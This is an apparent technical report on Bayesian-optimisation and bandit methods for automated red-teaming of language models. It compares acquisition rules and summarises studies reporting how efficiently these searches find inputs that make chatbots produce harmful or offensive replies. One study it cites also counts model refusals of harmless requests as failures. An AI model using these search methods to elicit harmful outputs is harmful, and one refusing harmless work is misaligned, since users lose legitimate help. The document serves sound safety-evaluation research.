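EI can be too small for a computer to represent when an input's predicted score is far below the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent is 0.97 and two inputs have predicted scores of 0.05 and 0.07, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The predictions are 46 and 45 standard deviations below the incumbent, and both EIs round to zero at standard precision. The computed slope is then also zero, so a search that follows the slope cannot move from either input.

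Ament, Daulton and colleagues (2023), in *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization*, found that EI and its batch versions vanish in this way over large regions, and that the problem generally worsens with more observations and more dimensions. Their remedy, LogEI, calculates the logarithm of EI directly:

$$\mathrm{LogEI}(x)=\log\sigma+\log\left(\varphi(z)+z\,\Phi(z)\right)$$

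The software evaluates the second term with a formula that stays accurate when $z$ is very negative. The two inputs now have values of about −1,070 and −1,025, so the slope is clear. Because the logarithm preserves order, the input with the highest EI is still the best one.

Batches need a further change because a simulated draw in which no member beats the incumbent gives no slope, since moving the inputs slightly leaves the result at zero. If a batch has one chance in 100,000 of an improvement, 1,000 draws will almost always produce an estimate of exactly zero. The batch version, qLogEI, therefore replaces the sharp corner of $\max(0,\cdot)$ with a smooth curve that stays slightly above zero, and replaces the maximum over the batch with a smooth approximation. *A Modular Agentic Framework for Synthetically Constrained Multi-Objective Hit-to-Lead Optimization* (2026), which describes a system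 for improving candidate drugs, uses qLogEI to choose batches.

Depending on the function being optimised, qLogEI can do far better than q-EI or no better. Zhan and colleagues compared the two with batches of 16, measuring regret, the gap between the best value found and the true optimum. On a smooth 30-dimensional bowl, average regret was 468 with q-EI and 0.46 with qLogEI. On the Rastrigin function, which has many local optima, it was 244 with q-EI and 251 with qLogEI.

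*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) notes that LogEI could help through its numerical accuracy or because taking the logarithm changes the gradients. For a fixed pool, only the accuracy matters, because the software compares the listed inputs without using gradients. LogEI can then rank inputs that would otherwise tie because their EIs all round to zero.

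In older papers, "logEI" may mean EI for a surrogate fitted to the logarithms of the scores, a usage that *Derivation of Closed Form of Expected Improvement for Gaussian Process* (2024) explains. The software libraries BoTorch and Optuna use the newer meaning.

### How the batch rules compare

For small batches, maximising q-EI over all members at once tends to work better than the shortcuts, but it takes more computation. Wang and colleagues compared it with the mixed constant liar on four standard test functions with two to six dimensions, repeating each search 100 times from different starting points. Joint maximisation found better solutions on all four.

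In 2016, Marmin and colleagues compared joint maximisation with constant liar on an eight-input formula for water flow through a borehole, running 50 searches that each began with 80 tests. In the first round, joint maximisation gave a q-EI 6% higher than constant liar for batches of four and 7% higher for batches of eight. Even with the fast gradient, it took 127 seconds to choose a batch of eight, compared with 16 seconds for constant liar. When they assumed that evaluations were instantaneous, constant liar made faster progress. With two-minute evaluations the two methods were about level for batches of eight, and with one-hour evaluations joint maximisation was clearly better. Long agent runs therefore justify more careful selection than short chat replies do, because choosing the batch takes less time relative to testing it.

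An earlier paper, *Differentiating the multipoint Expected Improvement for optimal batch design* (Marmin, Chevalier and Ginsbourger, 2015), is less favourable to q-EI. It compares q-EI with two versions of batch upper confidence bound, which ranks inputs by predicted score plus a multiple of the standard deviation and treats pending inputs as Kriging believer does. The tests used ten batches of six on each of 50 functions drawn from a Gaussian process, and every method used that exact process as its surrogate. At the end, q-EI had the best result on only 30% of the functions, against 52% and 18% for the other two. It still had the best average, because the other two did much worse on their bad functions. It took 4.1 times as much computing and fell behind one of them in the middle rounds. Maximising q-EI is the best choice when one round remains, but it ignores how a batch's results would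 improve the surrogate for later rounds.

These studies used batches of at most a few inputs. Zhan and colleagues tested batches of up to 128 on 60 problems made from ten test functions in 2 to 30 dimensions. They ran every search 30 times, with 256 to 1,024 evaluations after the starting sample. Their own rule makes each batch member by taking the best input so far and changing a different random selection of its coordinates to maximise EI. The table shows on how many of the 60 problems their rule did significantly better than each alternative, so a lower number is better for the alternative.

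| Rival rule | Batches of 4 | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q-EI | 52 | 52 | 45 |
| qLogEI | 47 | 48 | 33 |
| Kriging believer | 50 | 47 | 45 |
| Pseudo expected improvement | 51 | 47 | 36 |
| Thompson sampling in local regions | 35 | 34 | 44 |

Zhan and colleagues argue that joint rules are often unsuitable for large batches, but of the ten other methods in their study, qLogEI, a joint rule, came closest to their own at a batch size of 128. TuRBO, which uses Thompson sampling in local regions, did best of the ten at batch sizes of 4 and 16. The comparison does not separate the effects of the rules from those of the algorithms used to carry them out, because Kriging believer and pseudo expected improvement used a genetic algorithm, while q-EI and qLogEI used a gradient method.

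The winning rule does not carry over directly to a pool of texts, because changing some coordinates of an embedding may give a point that matches no text. It would fit a grid of attributes better, where the team could keep most features of its most harmful test and vary the rest.

### How large a batch can be

Zhan and colleagues also ran their rule with batch sizes from 1 to 128, keeping the number of evaluations fixed. The table gives the average regret (lower is better) on four of the problems, with random search for comparison.

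| Test function | One at a time | Batches of 32 | Batches of 128 | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwefel, 10 dimensions | 641 | 995 | 1,490 | 2,360 |
| Schwefel, 20 dimensions | 2,010 | 2,070 | 3,060 | 5,460 |
| Rastrigin, 20 dimensions | 57 | 71 | 94 | 230 |
| Levy, 20 dimensions | 1.1 | 4.3 | 11.7 | 76 |

The researchers conclude that the speed-up is nearly proportional to the batch size up to 32 and then tails off. This is generous for some functions, such as Levy, where regret at 32 was already about four times that of one-at-a-time search. But even batches of 128 did far better than random search on these problems. When they counted rounds instead of evaluations, larger batches always did better, and that is the relevant comparison for a team short of time rather than money.

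The number of rounds probably matters as well as the batch size. In 20 dimensions, batches of 128 left only eight rounds after the starting sample, while batches of 32 left 32 rounds. The team's plan falls between the two, with 19 rounds after its random first one. All these tests used exact scores on mathematical functions, so they are weak evidence of how much a search over text would lose.

### Refilling slots as they come free

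The calculation hardly changes if the team refills each slot as soon as a run ends (asynchronous search) instead of waiting for the whole batch (synchronous search). Wang and colleagues keep the inputs still running in the q-EI formula, average over their unknown scores, and optimise only the new inputs. Greedy construction already does this, since it treats every chosen input as pending.

The time saved can be large when run times vary. If 99 runs in every batch of 100 take ten minutes and the other takes 100 minutes, twenty synchronous rounds last over 33 hours, and the slots are idle for 89% of that time. Refilling each slot as soon as its run ends would finish the same 2,000 evaluations in under four hours, or somewhat longer if a slow run starts near the end.

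Asynchronous search reduces the running time but not the number of evaluations. With 100 slots in constant use, 99 results are outstanding at each choice after the start. In a synchronous search, only the last choice in each batch is missing that many. For example, the 1,401st choice can draw on 1,400 results in a synchronous search but only 1,301 in an asynchronous one. Wang and colleagues describe the asynchronous method without testing it, so their experiments do not measure how much the missing results affect the search.

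The choice also has to be quick. If runs last ten minutes on average, one of the 100 slots comes free every six seconds, and slots sit idle if each selection takes longer than that. When runs finish faster than the software can choose, Wang and colleagues suggest waiting until several slots are free and filling them together. Refilling ten at a time would leave about a minute to choose each batch.

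Run times can also bias the early data. An agent that refuses at the first step finishes long before one that carries out a harmful task, so refusals may reach the surrogate first and make a dangerous group of inputs look safe. The slower results correct this when they arrive, but by then the team may have run many evaluations on other inputs.

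## Tests of the method on language models

Most of the evidence on batch rules comes from tests on mathematical functions. The most thorough test on language models is the 2023 study by Lee and colleagues, whose method, Bayesian red teaming, uses expected improvement but not its batch version, q-EI. The models they tested are now obsolete, so the results are evidence about the search method but don't show how often current models fail.

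### The objective

The judge in Lee and colleagues' experiments gives each output a score between −1 and 1, and any score above 0 counts as a failure. The aim is to find as many failures as possible while keeping them varied. They measure variety with Self-BLEU, which compares each text in a set with the others and rises as the texts share more words and word pairs. At each step the search looks for the untested input $u$ with the highest value of

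$$L(u)=f(u)-\lambda\,g(u)$$

Here $f(u)$ is the judge's score, $g(u)$ is the overlap in wording between $u$ and the failures already found, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The software can calculate $g$ without running the target model, so only $f$ needs a surrogate. The penalty lowers an input's predicted value but not its uncertainty. Suppose overlap runs from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.3. An input with an overlap of 0.6 loses 0.18 and one with an overlap of 0.2 loses 0.06, so the second has the higher value after the penalty unless its predicted score is at least 0.12 lower.

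The software automatically raises $\lambda$ by 1% when the failures found so far overlap more than a chosen limit, and lowers it by about as much when the overlap falls more than one point below the limit. In the chatbot experiments, the researchers set the limit just below the overlap that the competing methods had produced. The search's failures are therefore slightly more varied than the competitors' by design, and the informative result is the number of failures it found at that level of variety. Self-BLEU also measures only wording, so two requests for the same thing in different words count as varied.

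In a second change, Lee and colleagues cap past scores at 0, the failure threshold, when they calculate the incumbent. Under ordinary EI, once one output has scored 0.9, an input with a predicted score of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an EI of almost 0, although it is very probably another failure. With the cap, and leaving the overlap penalty aside, its EI is 0.3. For inputs this far above the threshold, EI is practically equal to the predicted score, so the search ranks likely failures by predicted score and uncertainty hardly matters.

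### The batch rule and the edits

Each search starts with 50 random inputs and continues in batches of 10. For each batch, the software shortlists the 200 inputs with the highest EI and takes the best one. It then adds nine more, one at a time, each time choosing the input that makes the determinant of the batch's covariance matrix largest. This is a greedy version of a determinantal point process, without the random draws.

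Adding an input to the batch multiplies the determinant by the variance that would remain in that input's predicted score if the scores of the rest of the batch were known. After the first pick, the rule therefore selects the shortlisted input with the largest remaining variance, regardless of EI. If the input ranked 200th has a remaining standard deviation of 0.12 and the one ranked second has 0.10, the rule selects the 200th, even if its EI is much lower. Under q-EI, uncertainty would count only to the extent that it made an input more likely to beat the incumbent and the rest of the batch.

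The experiments also used small batches. With a budget of 20,000 evaluations, batches of 10 allow 1,995 rounds after the starting sample, while the team in the running example has 19. The experiments are therefore closer to a one-at-a-time search than to the team's plan, and they do not show how much performance would be lost with batches of 100.

The version with edits uses two Gaussian processes: the selector, which is used to choose pool members, and the editor, which is used to choose edits. The selector predicts the best score that each pool member could reach if up to three of its words changed. It is trained on the original texts, each paired with the score of its edited version. The editor predicts the score of a particular edited text. Once a pool member has been chosen, the software edits it in three steps, each time making the one-word replacement with the highest EI. It considers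 at most 20 words per step and 40 replacements for each word, so it compares at most 2,400 edits for each text it tests.

A search with 20,000 evaluations on a pool of 116,000 inputs took 3 hours on one GPU without edits and 13 hours with them. The software used at most 1,000 past results for each fit.

### Results on BlenderBot

The table gives the percentage of 20,000 evaluations of BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot, that were judged failures. Language models wrote the first two pools. ConvAI2 and Empathetic Dialogues contain ordinary conversation, and the last pool, Bot Adversarial Dialogue, comes from conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

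| Pool and size | Random | Most offensive inputs | Standard search | Standard search with ratings | Search with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Bloom, 1 million | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 39.1 |
| Written by OPT-66B, 500,000 | 4.2 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 52.5 | 70.8 |
| ConvAI2, 116,000 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 44.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues, 63,000 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 41.3 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue, 63,000 | 25.2 | 57.2 | 50.2 | 57.5 | 65.2 |

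Standard search found between two and thirteen times as many failures as random testing. Its largest relative gain was on the Bloom pool, where failures were rarest. At that pool's failure rate of 0.8%, the 50 random inputs at the start would contain no failures about two times in three. The search could still make progress because the judge gave graded scores. A reply that scores −0.2 is harmless under the rule, but inputs similar to the one that produced it are probably more promising than inputs whose replies score −0.9. With a pass-or-fail judge, the surrogate would usually have had nothing to learn from in the first round.

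The second column shows a much simpler method, which uses the judge to rate how offensive each input is and tests the 20,000 with the highest ratings. It doesn't use the target's replies to choose inputs. On the hostile pool it found failures in 57.2% of evaluations, compared with 50.2% for standard search, and on the OPT-66B pool it found nearly four times as many as standard search. The fair comparison is with the version of the search that also gets the ratings. Learning from replies gave that version an advantage of 11 percentage points on the OPT-66B pool, 4.6 on the Bloom pool and only 0.3 on the hostile pool (about 60 extra failures in 20,000 evaluations). The two methods tied on ConvAI2. If a classifier takes little compute to run, the ranking is worth trying before building anything more elaborate.

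Some of the low percentages are better results than they look. The random sample suggests that the ConvAI2 pool contained about 1,300 failures, so no method restricted to that pool could have exceeded a success rate of 6.4%. Standard search found roughly two-thirds of these failures after testing 17% of the pool. In Empathetic Dialogues, it found about four-fifths of the failures after testing 32% of the pool. Edits helped so much on these two pools largely because standard search was running out of failures to find.

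Lee and colleagues also compared the method with two text generators, one that imitates examples of successful inputs and one fine-tuned on them. On the Bloom pool, the fine-tuned generator had a success rate of 12.0%, against 39.1% for the search with edits, even though the generator's training used the target's replies to the entire pool, a million runs outside the 20,000 in the budget. Against another chatbot, GODEL, on the hostile pool, the fine-tuned generator did slightly better than the search with edits, at 53.5% against 51.5%, though the failures it found were much more alike.

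The method also worked with fewer evaluations on larger models. With 5,000 evaluations on the hostile pool, random testing found failures in 10.7% of a GPT-3.5 chatbot's replies and standard search in 40.4%. On a second GPT-3.5 chatbot, with a sarcastic persona, the figures were 35.5% and 76.3%. With 10,000 evaluations on GPT-3, standard search raised the rate of toxic continuations from 34.1% to 50.6%. With 5,000 evaluations on the image generator Stable Diffusion, the failure rate was 5.5% with random testing, 27.6% with standard search and 71.3% with edits.

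### What counted as a failure

In the chatbot experiments, the judge scored the input and the reply together, so an offensive input could push the score above 0 even when the reply was mild. This probably helps explain why the simple ranking did so well. In the GPT-3 experiments, the judge scored only the continuation, and the most offensive inputs caused failures less often than random ones (24.0% against 34.1%). The target, the pool and the classifier also differed between the two sets of experiments, so comparing them cannot establish whether the scoring explains the ranking's success.

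A stricter experiment removed every input that the judge rated offensive. The success rate of the search with edits and ratings then fell from 41.2% to 15.6% on the Bloom pool and from 45.0% to 21.2% on ConvAI2. Random testing of the filtered pools found failures in 0.6% and 0.8% of evaluations, so the search still found failures about 26 times as often.

The count from human raters was less favourable. The researchers took 500 tests from each of three methods on ConvAI2 and had three people vote on each exchange.

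| Method | Judged failures | Failures according to people | Failures according to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator that imitates examples | 55 | 48 | 21 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 89 | 48 | 25 |
| Search with edits | 224 | 186 | 131 |

People rejected 42% of the cases that the judge had marked as failures in the search with edits, and found 55 failures that the judge had missed. Including the failures that the judge missed, people still confirmed almost four times as many failures from the search as from either generator. They also confirmed a larger share of the marked failures from the search than from the generators, even though a search that maximises a judge's score might be expected to collect the judge's mistakes.

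### How the set-up kept noise out

These experiments mostly avoided random scores. The chatbots BlenderBot, GODEL and DialoGPT used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next word, so each input had one fixed reply. For GPT-3, Lee and colleagues looked up continuations and their toxicity scores in a public dataset instead of running the model. Fixed classifiers scored the outputs, always giving the same text the same score.

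The two GPT-3.5 chatbots may have been an exception, since they ran with the decoding settings from OpenAI's own examples. The results do not show whether their replies varied, because the search never tests an input twice. A failure that would occur once in twenty runs counts the same as one that would occur every time. The reported standard deviations, at most 1.44 points for BlenderBot, come from repeating the whole search three times. They mostly reflect the different starting samples and do not measure how often a given failure would recur.

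The printed formulas for the surrogate have no noise term, but the software may have added one. The paper names SingleTaskGP, a model from the BoTorch library. In BoTorch's current version, unless the user supplies the noise variance, this model estimates one from the data and applies it to every input. If Lee and colleagues kept a similar default, their surrogate treated some of the sharp differences between similar inputs as random error, even where the scores contained none. A single variance would still poorly describe a language model that always refuses one input but answers another differently from run to run.

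### Thompson sampling on newer models

More recent work often treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. A common method is Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible reward for each option and chooses the option with the highest draw.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, searched combinations of 50,500 requests and 13,311 phrasing techniques. Pairing one of each gives about 670 million combinations, too many to score in full, so at each step the program draws 500 at random. A neural network with 2,201 weights predicts the reward of each, with an uncertainty, from embeddings compressed to 10 dimensions. The program then makes a Thompson draw for each combination and picks the one with the highest draw. A separate model writes the input from that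 combination, the target replies, and the program updates the network with the judge's verdict.

They compared this with random combination, using 10,000 evaluations per search. One setting of the network favoured exploration and the other exploitation. The table shows the number of judged failures and, in brackets, the number of distinct requests they came from.

| Target | Random | Thompson sampling, more exploration | Thompson sampling, more exploitation |
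|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

On Llama-3-70B, the exploiting version found five times as many failures as random combination, but they came from only 22% more distinct requests. It was mostly finding new phrasings for requests that had already caused failures. The exploring version found far fewer failures but 53% more distinct requests than random combination, and it found the most distinct requests on all three targets. Which version is better depends on whether developers need many examples of each weakness or a longer list of weaknesses.

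The network trained on Mistral-7B also worked on Llama-3-70B without retraining. It found failures in 18.4% or 25.4% of evaluations, depending on the setting, compared with 8.8% for random combination. The adaptive search took about as long as the random one because most of the compute went to running the language models. Each search on a 70-billion-parameter target took between 100 and 120 GPU-hours.

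*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, September 2026) applied Thompson sampling to much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its program chooses among only 12 risk categories. If a category has produced $f$ failures in $n$ tests, the program draws its failure rate from a beta distribution with parameters $f+1$ and $n-f+1$. Three failures in ten tests give an average draw of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and 30 in 100 give 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the less tested category gets very high draws more often. After the program picks a category, a language model called the Challenger writes the input, using recent results and sometimes a stored test case.

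The searches ran for 1,000 rounds on two collections of text cases and 3,200 rounds on one for agents, with one test per round. For every target with a baseline, the searches found failures at a higher rate than replaying the stored cases unchanged. The difference was largest for agents, where replay found almost no failures. Zhang and colleagues define failure broadly, including unsupported claims and refusals of harmless requests, so these are not rates of harmful behaviour.

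It is hard to know how much of the gain came from Thompson sampling, because CART differs from replay in both choosing what to test next and writing new inputs. The experiments have no control in which the same Challenger writes inputs for randomly chosen categories, which would separate the two effects. Another experiment suggests that the writing matters a great deal. It tested Kimi K2.6 with all 49 pairings of seven models as Challenger and judge, using the same selection rule throughout. Failure rates ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, while replay gave between 0% and 5.5%. The choice of Challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation among the 49 results and the choice of judge for 5.6%, although Zhang and colleagues still warn against relying on a single judge. GPT-5.5 averaged 57.8% as Challenger, and no other model averaged more than 26%.

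CART also gains little from running evaluations in parallel within one search, since each round depends on the previous round's result. Zhang and colleagues suggest running separate searches side by side, but searches that don't share results may waste evaluations on the same weaknesses.

### Learned generators and evolutionary search

Some generators learn during the search. Reinforcement learning adjusts a generator's weights to make it more likely to write inputs that the judge scores highly. The generator then tends to produce variations on its first few successes, and much of the research is about preventing this.

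In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the generator from returning to the same failures by changing the target during the search. At regular intervals they train the target to refuse the inputs found so far, so that these no longer earn a reward, and then restart the generator. To compare methods, they fine-tuned four small models on the failures each method had found and measured how often those models then withstood attacks from a range of methods. The average was 39.6% without fine-tuning, 81.5% with failures from REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, and 82.9% with failures from a method that adds a bonus for novelty. It was 91.0% with failures from a GFlowNet, which learns to generate inputs with probability proportional to their reward instead of always pursuing the highest reward, and 99.7% when the researchers combined the GFlowNet with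 their own method.

This is a good measure for developers who want to repair a model, but it cannot be converted into failures per evaluation. Using the method also requires permission to retrain the target, which outside testers rarely have. One advantage over the searches in Lee and colleagues' study is that a single lucky result has limited influence, because the training objective is the average score over randomly sampled replies from the target.

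Evolutionary search keeps the inputs that score well, alters them and tests the results. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods, each with the same query budget, on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The evolutionary method found 47 validated failures, compared with 23 for AdvPrompter (a learned generator), 18 for fixed templates, 12 for human experts and 5 for random generation. Raising the limit on inputs from 1,000 to 2,000 added only two failures. Without the requirement to cover all six risk categories, the evolutionary method still found 44 failures, but in only two categories.

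These counts are small, and the paper gives two different numbers of failures without the evolutionary step, 35 in one table and 42 in another. The results are therefore weak evidence that the evolutionary step itself helps, though the gap between 47 and 5 is too large to come from chance alone.

Quality-diversity search is a form of evolutionary search that keeps the best input for each cell of a grid, such as one cell for each pairing of topic and style. The available comparison with a bandit was made under unequal conditions. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, Zymet and colleagues report that their bandit eventually got a harmful answer from Llama-3-70B for 93.4% of 400 requests, against 24.4% for Rainbow Teaming, a quality-diversity method whose result they took from an earlier paper. Their bandit had already trained on 10,000 evaluations of the same target and could try each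 request up to 150 times, for a total of up to 70,000 evaluations.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests q-EI. No published experiment appears to compare it with Thompson sampling or random search on a current language model, although a less visible one may exist. The closest evidence is indirect. Lee and colleagues showed that ordinary EI with a diversity rule beats random testing on old models with nearly noise-free scores, and Zymet and colleagues showed that Thompson sampling beats random combination on models from 2023 and 2024. The two studies used different inputs, judges and budgets, so their success rates don't show whether EI with a diversity rule or Thompson sampling works better.

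Research on improving prompts for ordinary tasks does not fill the gap either. *DRO-InstructZero* (2025) describes a method that fits a Gaussian process to the performance of instructions and uses EI or an upper confidence bound to choose the next one. It picks one candidate at a time and looks for the single instruction with the best average score over many examples. EI was designed for a setting much closer to this than to a search for many separate failures.

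A useful experiment would compare q-EI, Thompson sampling from the same surrogate, the shortlist rule of Lee and colleagues, random testing and ranking by offensiveness, with the same pool, target, judge and number of evaluations for each. Ranking by offensiveness takes little compute and was hard to beat on some pools. The experiment would also have to repeat each search many times. If one rule found failures in 10% of 2,000 evaluations and another in 12%, the difference would be only about twice its standard error even if every evaluation were independent. Evaluations within one search are not independent, because an early success leads to many tests of similar inputs, so two runs of the same rule could easily differ by more than two percentage points.

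## Searching for many failures instead of the single worst one

Expected improvement (EI) rewards an input only for beating the best score so far. A safety team usually wants to find many separate failures, most of which will not beat that score.

Suppose the team treats any score of 0.5 or more as a failure and has already found an input that scores 0.97. The surrogate makes these predictions for four untested inputs.

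| Input | Predicted score | Standard deviation | EI | Chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.000 | 100% |
| B | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.034 | 96% |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 37% |
| D | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.002 | 59% |

Input A is almost certain to cause a failure, but it has the lowest EI of the four.

Most of B's EI is also fictitious, because the Gaussian surrogate allows scores above the maximum of 1. Capping those scores at 1 would reduce B's EI to about 0.0075. Once an input scores exactly 1, all the remaining EI is fictitious. The search keeps testing inputs that look harmful or uncertain, but the balance between the two then depends on how much probability the surrogate gives to impossible scores.

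### Lowering the incumbent to the failure threshold

The cap that Lee and colleagues put on past scores is one answer to this mismatch. With $f$ for the judge's score and $\lambda g$ for the penalty on overlap in wording, their incumbent is

$$L^+=\max_i\left[\min(f(u_i),\,0)-\lambda\,g(u_i)\right]$$

where $u_i$ runs over the tested inputs and 0 is the failure threshold. Before the first failure, every score is at or below 0, so the cap changes nothing.

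After the first failure, and ignoring the penalty, EI is the average amount by which a score exceeds the threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, EI is 0.35 for input B and 0.15 for input A. The capped rule therefore tests B first, although A is more likely to cause a failure. This is reasonable if severe failures matter more to the team, but it does not maximise the number of failures found.

Even with the cap, batch expected improvement (q-EI) counts only the best member of a batch. If 100 inputs were all certain to score 0.8, the capped q-EI of the whole batch would be 0.3, the same as for one of them. Adding up the members' individual EIs would give 30, which counts every failure. But the sum does not account for correlations between scores, so it needs a separate rule to keep the batch varied, such as the determinant rule in Lee and colleagues' method.

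### Active search: the most failures within a budget

Active search aims to find as many failures as possible. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, studied it for laboratories that look for active chemical compounds and can test 96 or more at once. Each test gives $y=1$ for a hit or $y=0$ for a miss, and the value of the search is the sum of the $y$ values.

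When only one batch remains, the best choice is to test the inputs most likely to fail. Earlier in the search, a test can also be worth running for what it reveals about other inputs. Calculating that value exactly requires considering every possible sequence of batches and results, which is infeasible. Jiang and colleagues prove that no algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the largest number of failures that could be found on every problem.

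Their approximation, efficient nonmyopic search (ENS), assumes that the team will spend its whole remaining budget in one go after the current batch. If $r$ evaluations will be left after batch $X$, the value of $X$ is

$$\sum_{x\in X}P(y_x=1)\;+\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{sum of the } r \text{ highest failure probabilities, given the results for } X\right]$$

Suppose 11 evaluations remain and the team chooses one input at a time. Input E has a failure probability of 0.5 and resembles nothing else in the pool. Input F has a failure probability of 0.2, but the pool contains ten paraphrases of it, each with a failure probability of 0.9 if F causes a failure and 0.1 if it doesn't. Every other input has a failure probability of 0.3. Testing E first gives an expected 0.5 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.5 failures. Testing F first gives an expected 0.2 + 0.2 × (10 × 0.9) + 0.8 × (0.5 + 9 × 0.3) = 4.56 failures, because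 the team would then test the ten paraphrases if F causes a failure, and E and nine of the other inputs if it doesn't. ENS therefore tests F first. With one evaluation left it would test E, so it shifts from exploring to collecting failures without any setting to tune.

Jiang and colleagues tried batches of up to 100 on ten drug-discovery problems, each with a pool of more than 100,000 compounds. Fewer than 1.5% of the compounds were active, so 500 random tests would have found fewer than eight on average. The table shows how many active compounds each rule found in 500 tests.

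| Batch size | Highest probabilities | ENS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 295 |
| 20 | 258 | 291 |
| 50 | 240 | 281 |
| 100 | 208 | 264 |

With batches of 100 instead of single tests, which left only five rounds, the simple rule found 23% fewer hits and ENS found 11% fewer. Another rule filled part of each batch with the most uncertain compounds and the rest with those most likely to be hits. Even with the best mixing proportion, it found 172 hits at a batch size of 100, so adding compounds just because they were uncertain worked worse than ignoring uncertainty.

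A faster version of ENS picks the batch one member at a time and treats the members already picked as misses. This lowers the probabilities of similar candidates, so the next pick tends to lie elsewhere, much as constant liar with a low invented score spreads out a batch. With a batch size of 100, this version found 241 active compounds. A version that treated every pick as a hit kept the batch close together and found only 149.

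These results are encouraging for a team with 100,000 inputs and 100 parallel slots, but chemistry is an easier setting because each search started from a known active compound and every compound had a fixed label. Jiang and colleagues also warn that planning ahead may do harm if the surrogate is wrong. They could rule out over 98% of the candidates in each round without a full calculation, but *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) still describes the computing time ENS needs on large pools as a substantial challenge.

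### Level-set estimation: where the failures begin and end

Level-set estimation aims to classify every input in the pool as above or below a threshold $h$. The inputs above it form the superlevel set, which here is the set of all failures. In the method of Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, each input has an interval that extends $c$ standard deviations on either side of its predicted score. Once the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, the software classifies the input and stops considering it. Among the rest, it tests the input with the greatest ambiguity:

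$$a(x)=\min\left\{\mu(x)+c\,\sigma(x)-h,\;\;h-\mu(x)+c\,\sigma(x)\right\}=c\,\sigma(x)-|\mu(x)-h|$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the predicted score and $\sigma(x)$ is its standard deviation. The full method also narrows each interval by intersecting it with those from earlier rounds. Without that step, and with $c=1.96$, the formula is an older rule called straddle.

For the four inputs in the first table, straddle gives C the highest value, 0.49, and A the lowest, −0.09. It would test C, which is probably harmless, and skip A, a near-certain failure, because testing A would add nothing to what the team knows about the boundary.

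Level-set estimation is a poor way to collect failures on a small budget. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues argue in *Efficient nonmyopic batch active search* that the budget is often far too small to learn the boundary first and gather the positives afterwards. In their drug experiments, a classifier trained on about 5,000 labelled compounds picked 500 that it predicted were likely to be active, and 189 of them were. Always testing the compound most likely to be active found 289 active ones with 500 tests in total.

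The boundary would probably be even harder to learn for text. If an input has a predicted score of 0.2, an interval of three standard deviations lies entirely under 0.5 only when the standard deviation is below 0.1. In the earlier example of the insulting poem, an exact test of a close paraphrase reduced the standard deviation only from 0.30 to 0.20. After 2,000 tests, most of a pool of 100,000 inputs could still be unclassified.

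A map of the boundary is more useful after the team has found a weakness and wants to know how far it extends. Gotovos and colleagues also used the method to choose inputs in batches of 30, updating the standard deviations after each choice and the predicted scores only when results arrived. On measurements of internet delays and of algae in Lake Zurich, this was only slightly less efficient than testing one input at a time. Taking the 30 inputs with the highest straddle values was much worse, because many of them lay close together.

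Later work has adjusted the rule. Instead of setting $c$ by hand, Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, draw $c^2$ at each step from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so $c$ exceeds 1.96 about 15% of the time. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) choose the test that should most enlarge the region identified as above the threshold, which is closer to what a safety team needs than treating both sides of the boundary equally. Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, in *Truncated Variance Reduction*, use one rule for both optimisation and level-set estimation. It reduces uncertainty about the inputs that could still be the maximum when optimising, and about the inputs still unclassified when estimating a level set.

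### ProEval: testing the most uncertain of the probable failures

Huang and colleagues combine the two aims in ProEval. Their rule first restricts the search to probable failures and then tests the one whose score is most uncertain:

$$\alpha(x)=\begin{cases}\sigma^2(x) & \text{if } \mu(x)+\beta\,\sigma(x)\ge h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\beta=0$, an input qualifies if the surrogate gives it at least a 50% chance of being a failure. In the first table, A, B and D qualify, and the rule picks D because it has the largest variance. A negative $\beta$ is stricter. At $\beta=-1$, D no longer qualifies and the rule picks B.

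The method also makes use of tests that other models have already taken. If $N$ earlier models have answered the same inputs and $y_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on input $j$, the surrogate starts from the averages and covariances of those scores:

$$m_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_{ij},\qquad k_{jl}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_{ij}-m_j)(y_{il}-m_l)$$

Suppose two of four earlier models failed question 1, and one of those two was the only model to fail question 2. A new model's predicted score on question 2 starts at 0.25. If scores are exact, the prediction rises to 0.5 when the new model fails question 1 and falls to 0 when it passes.

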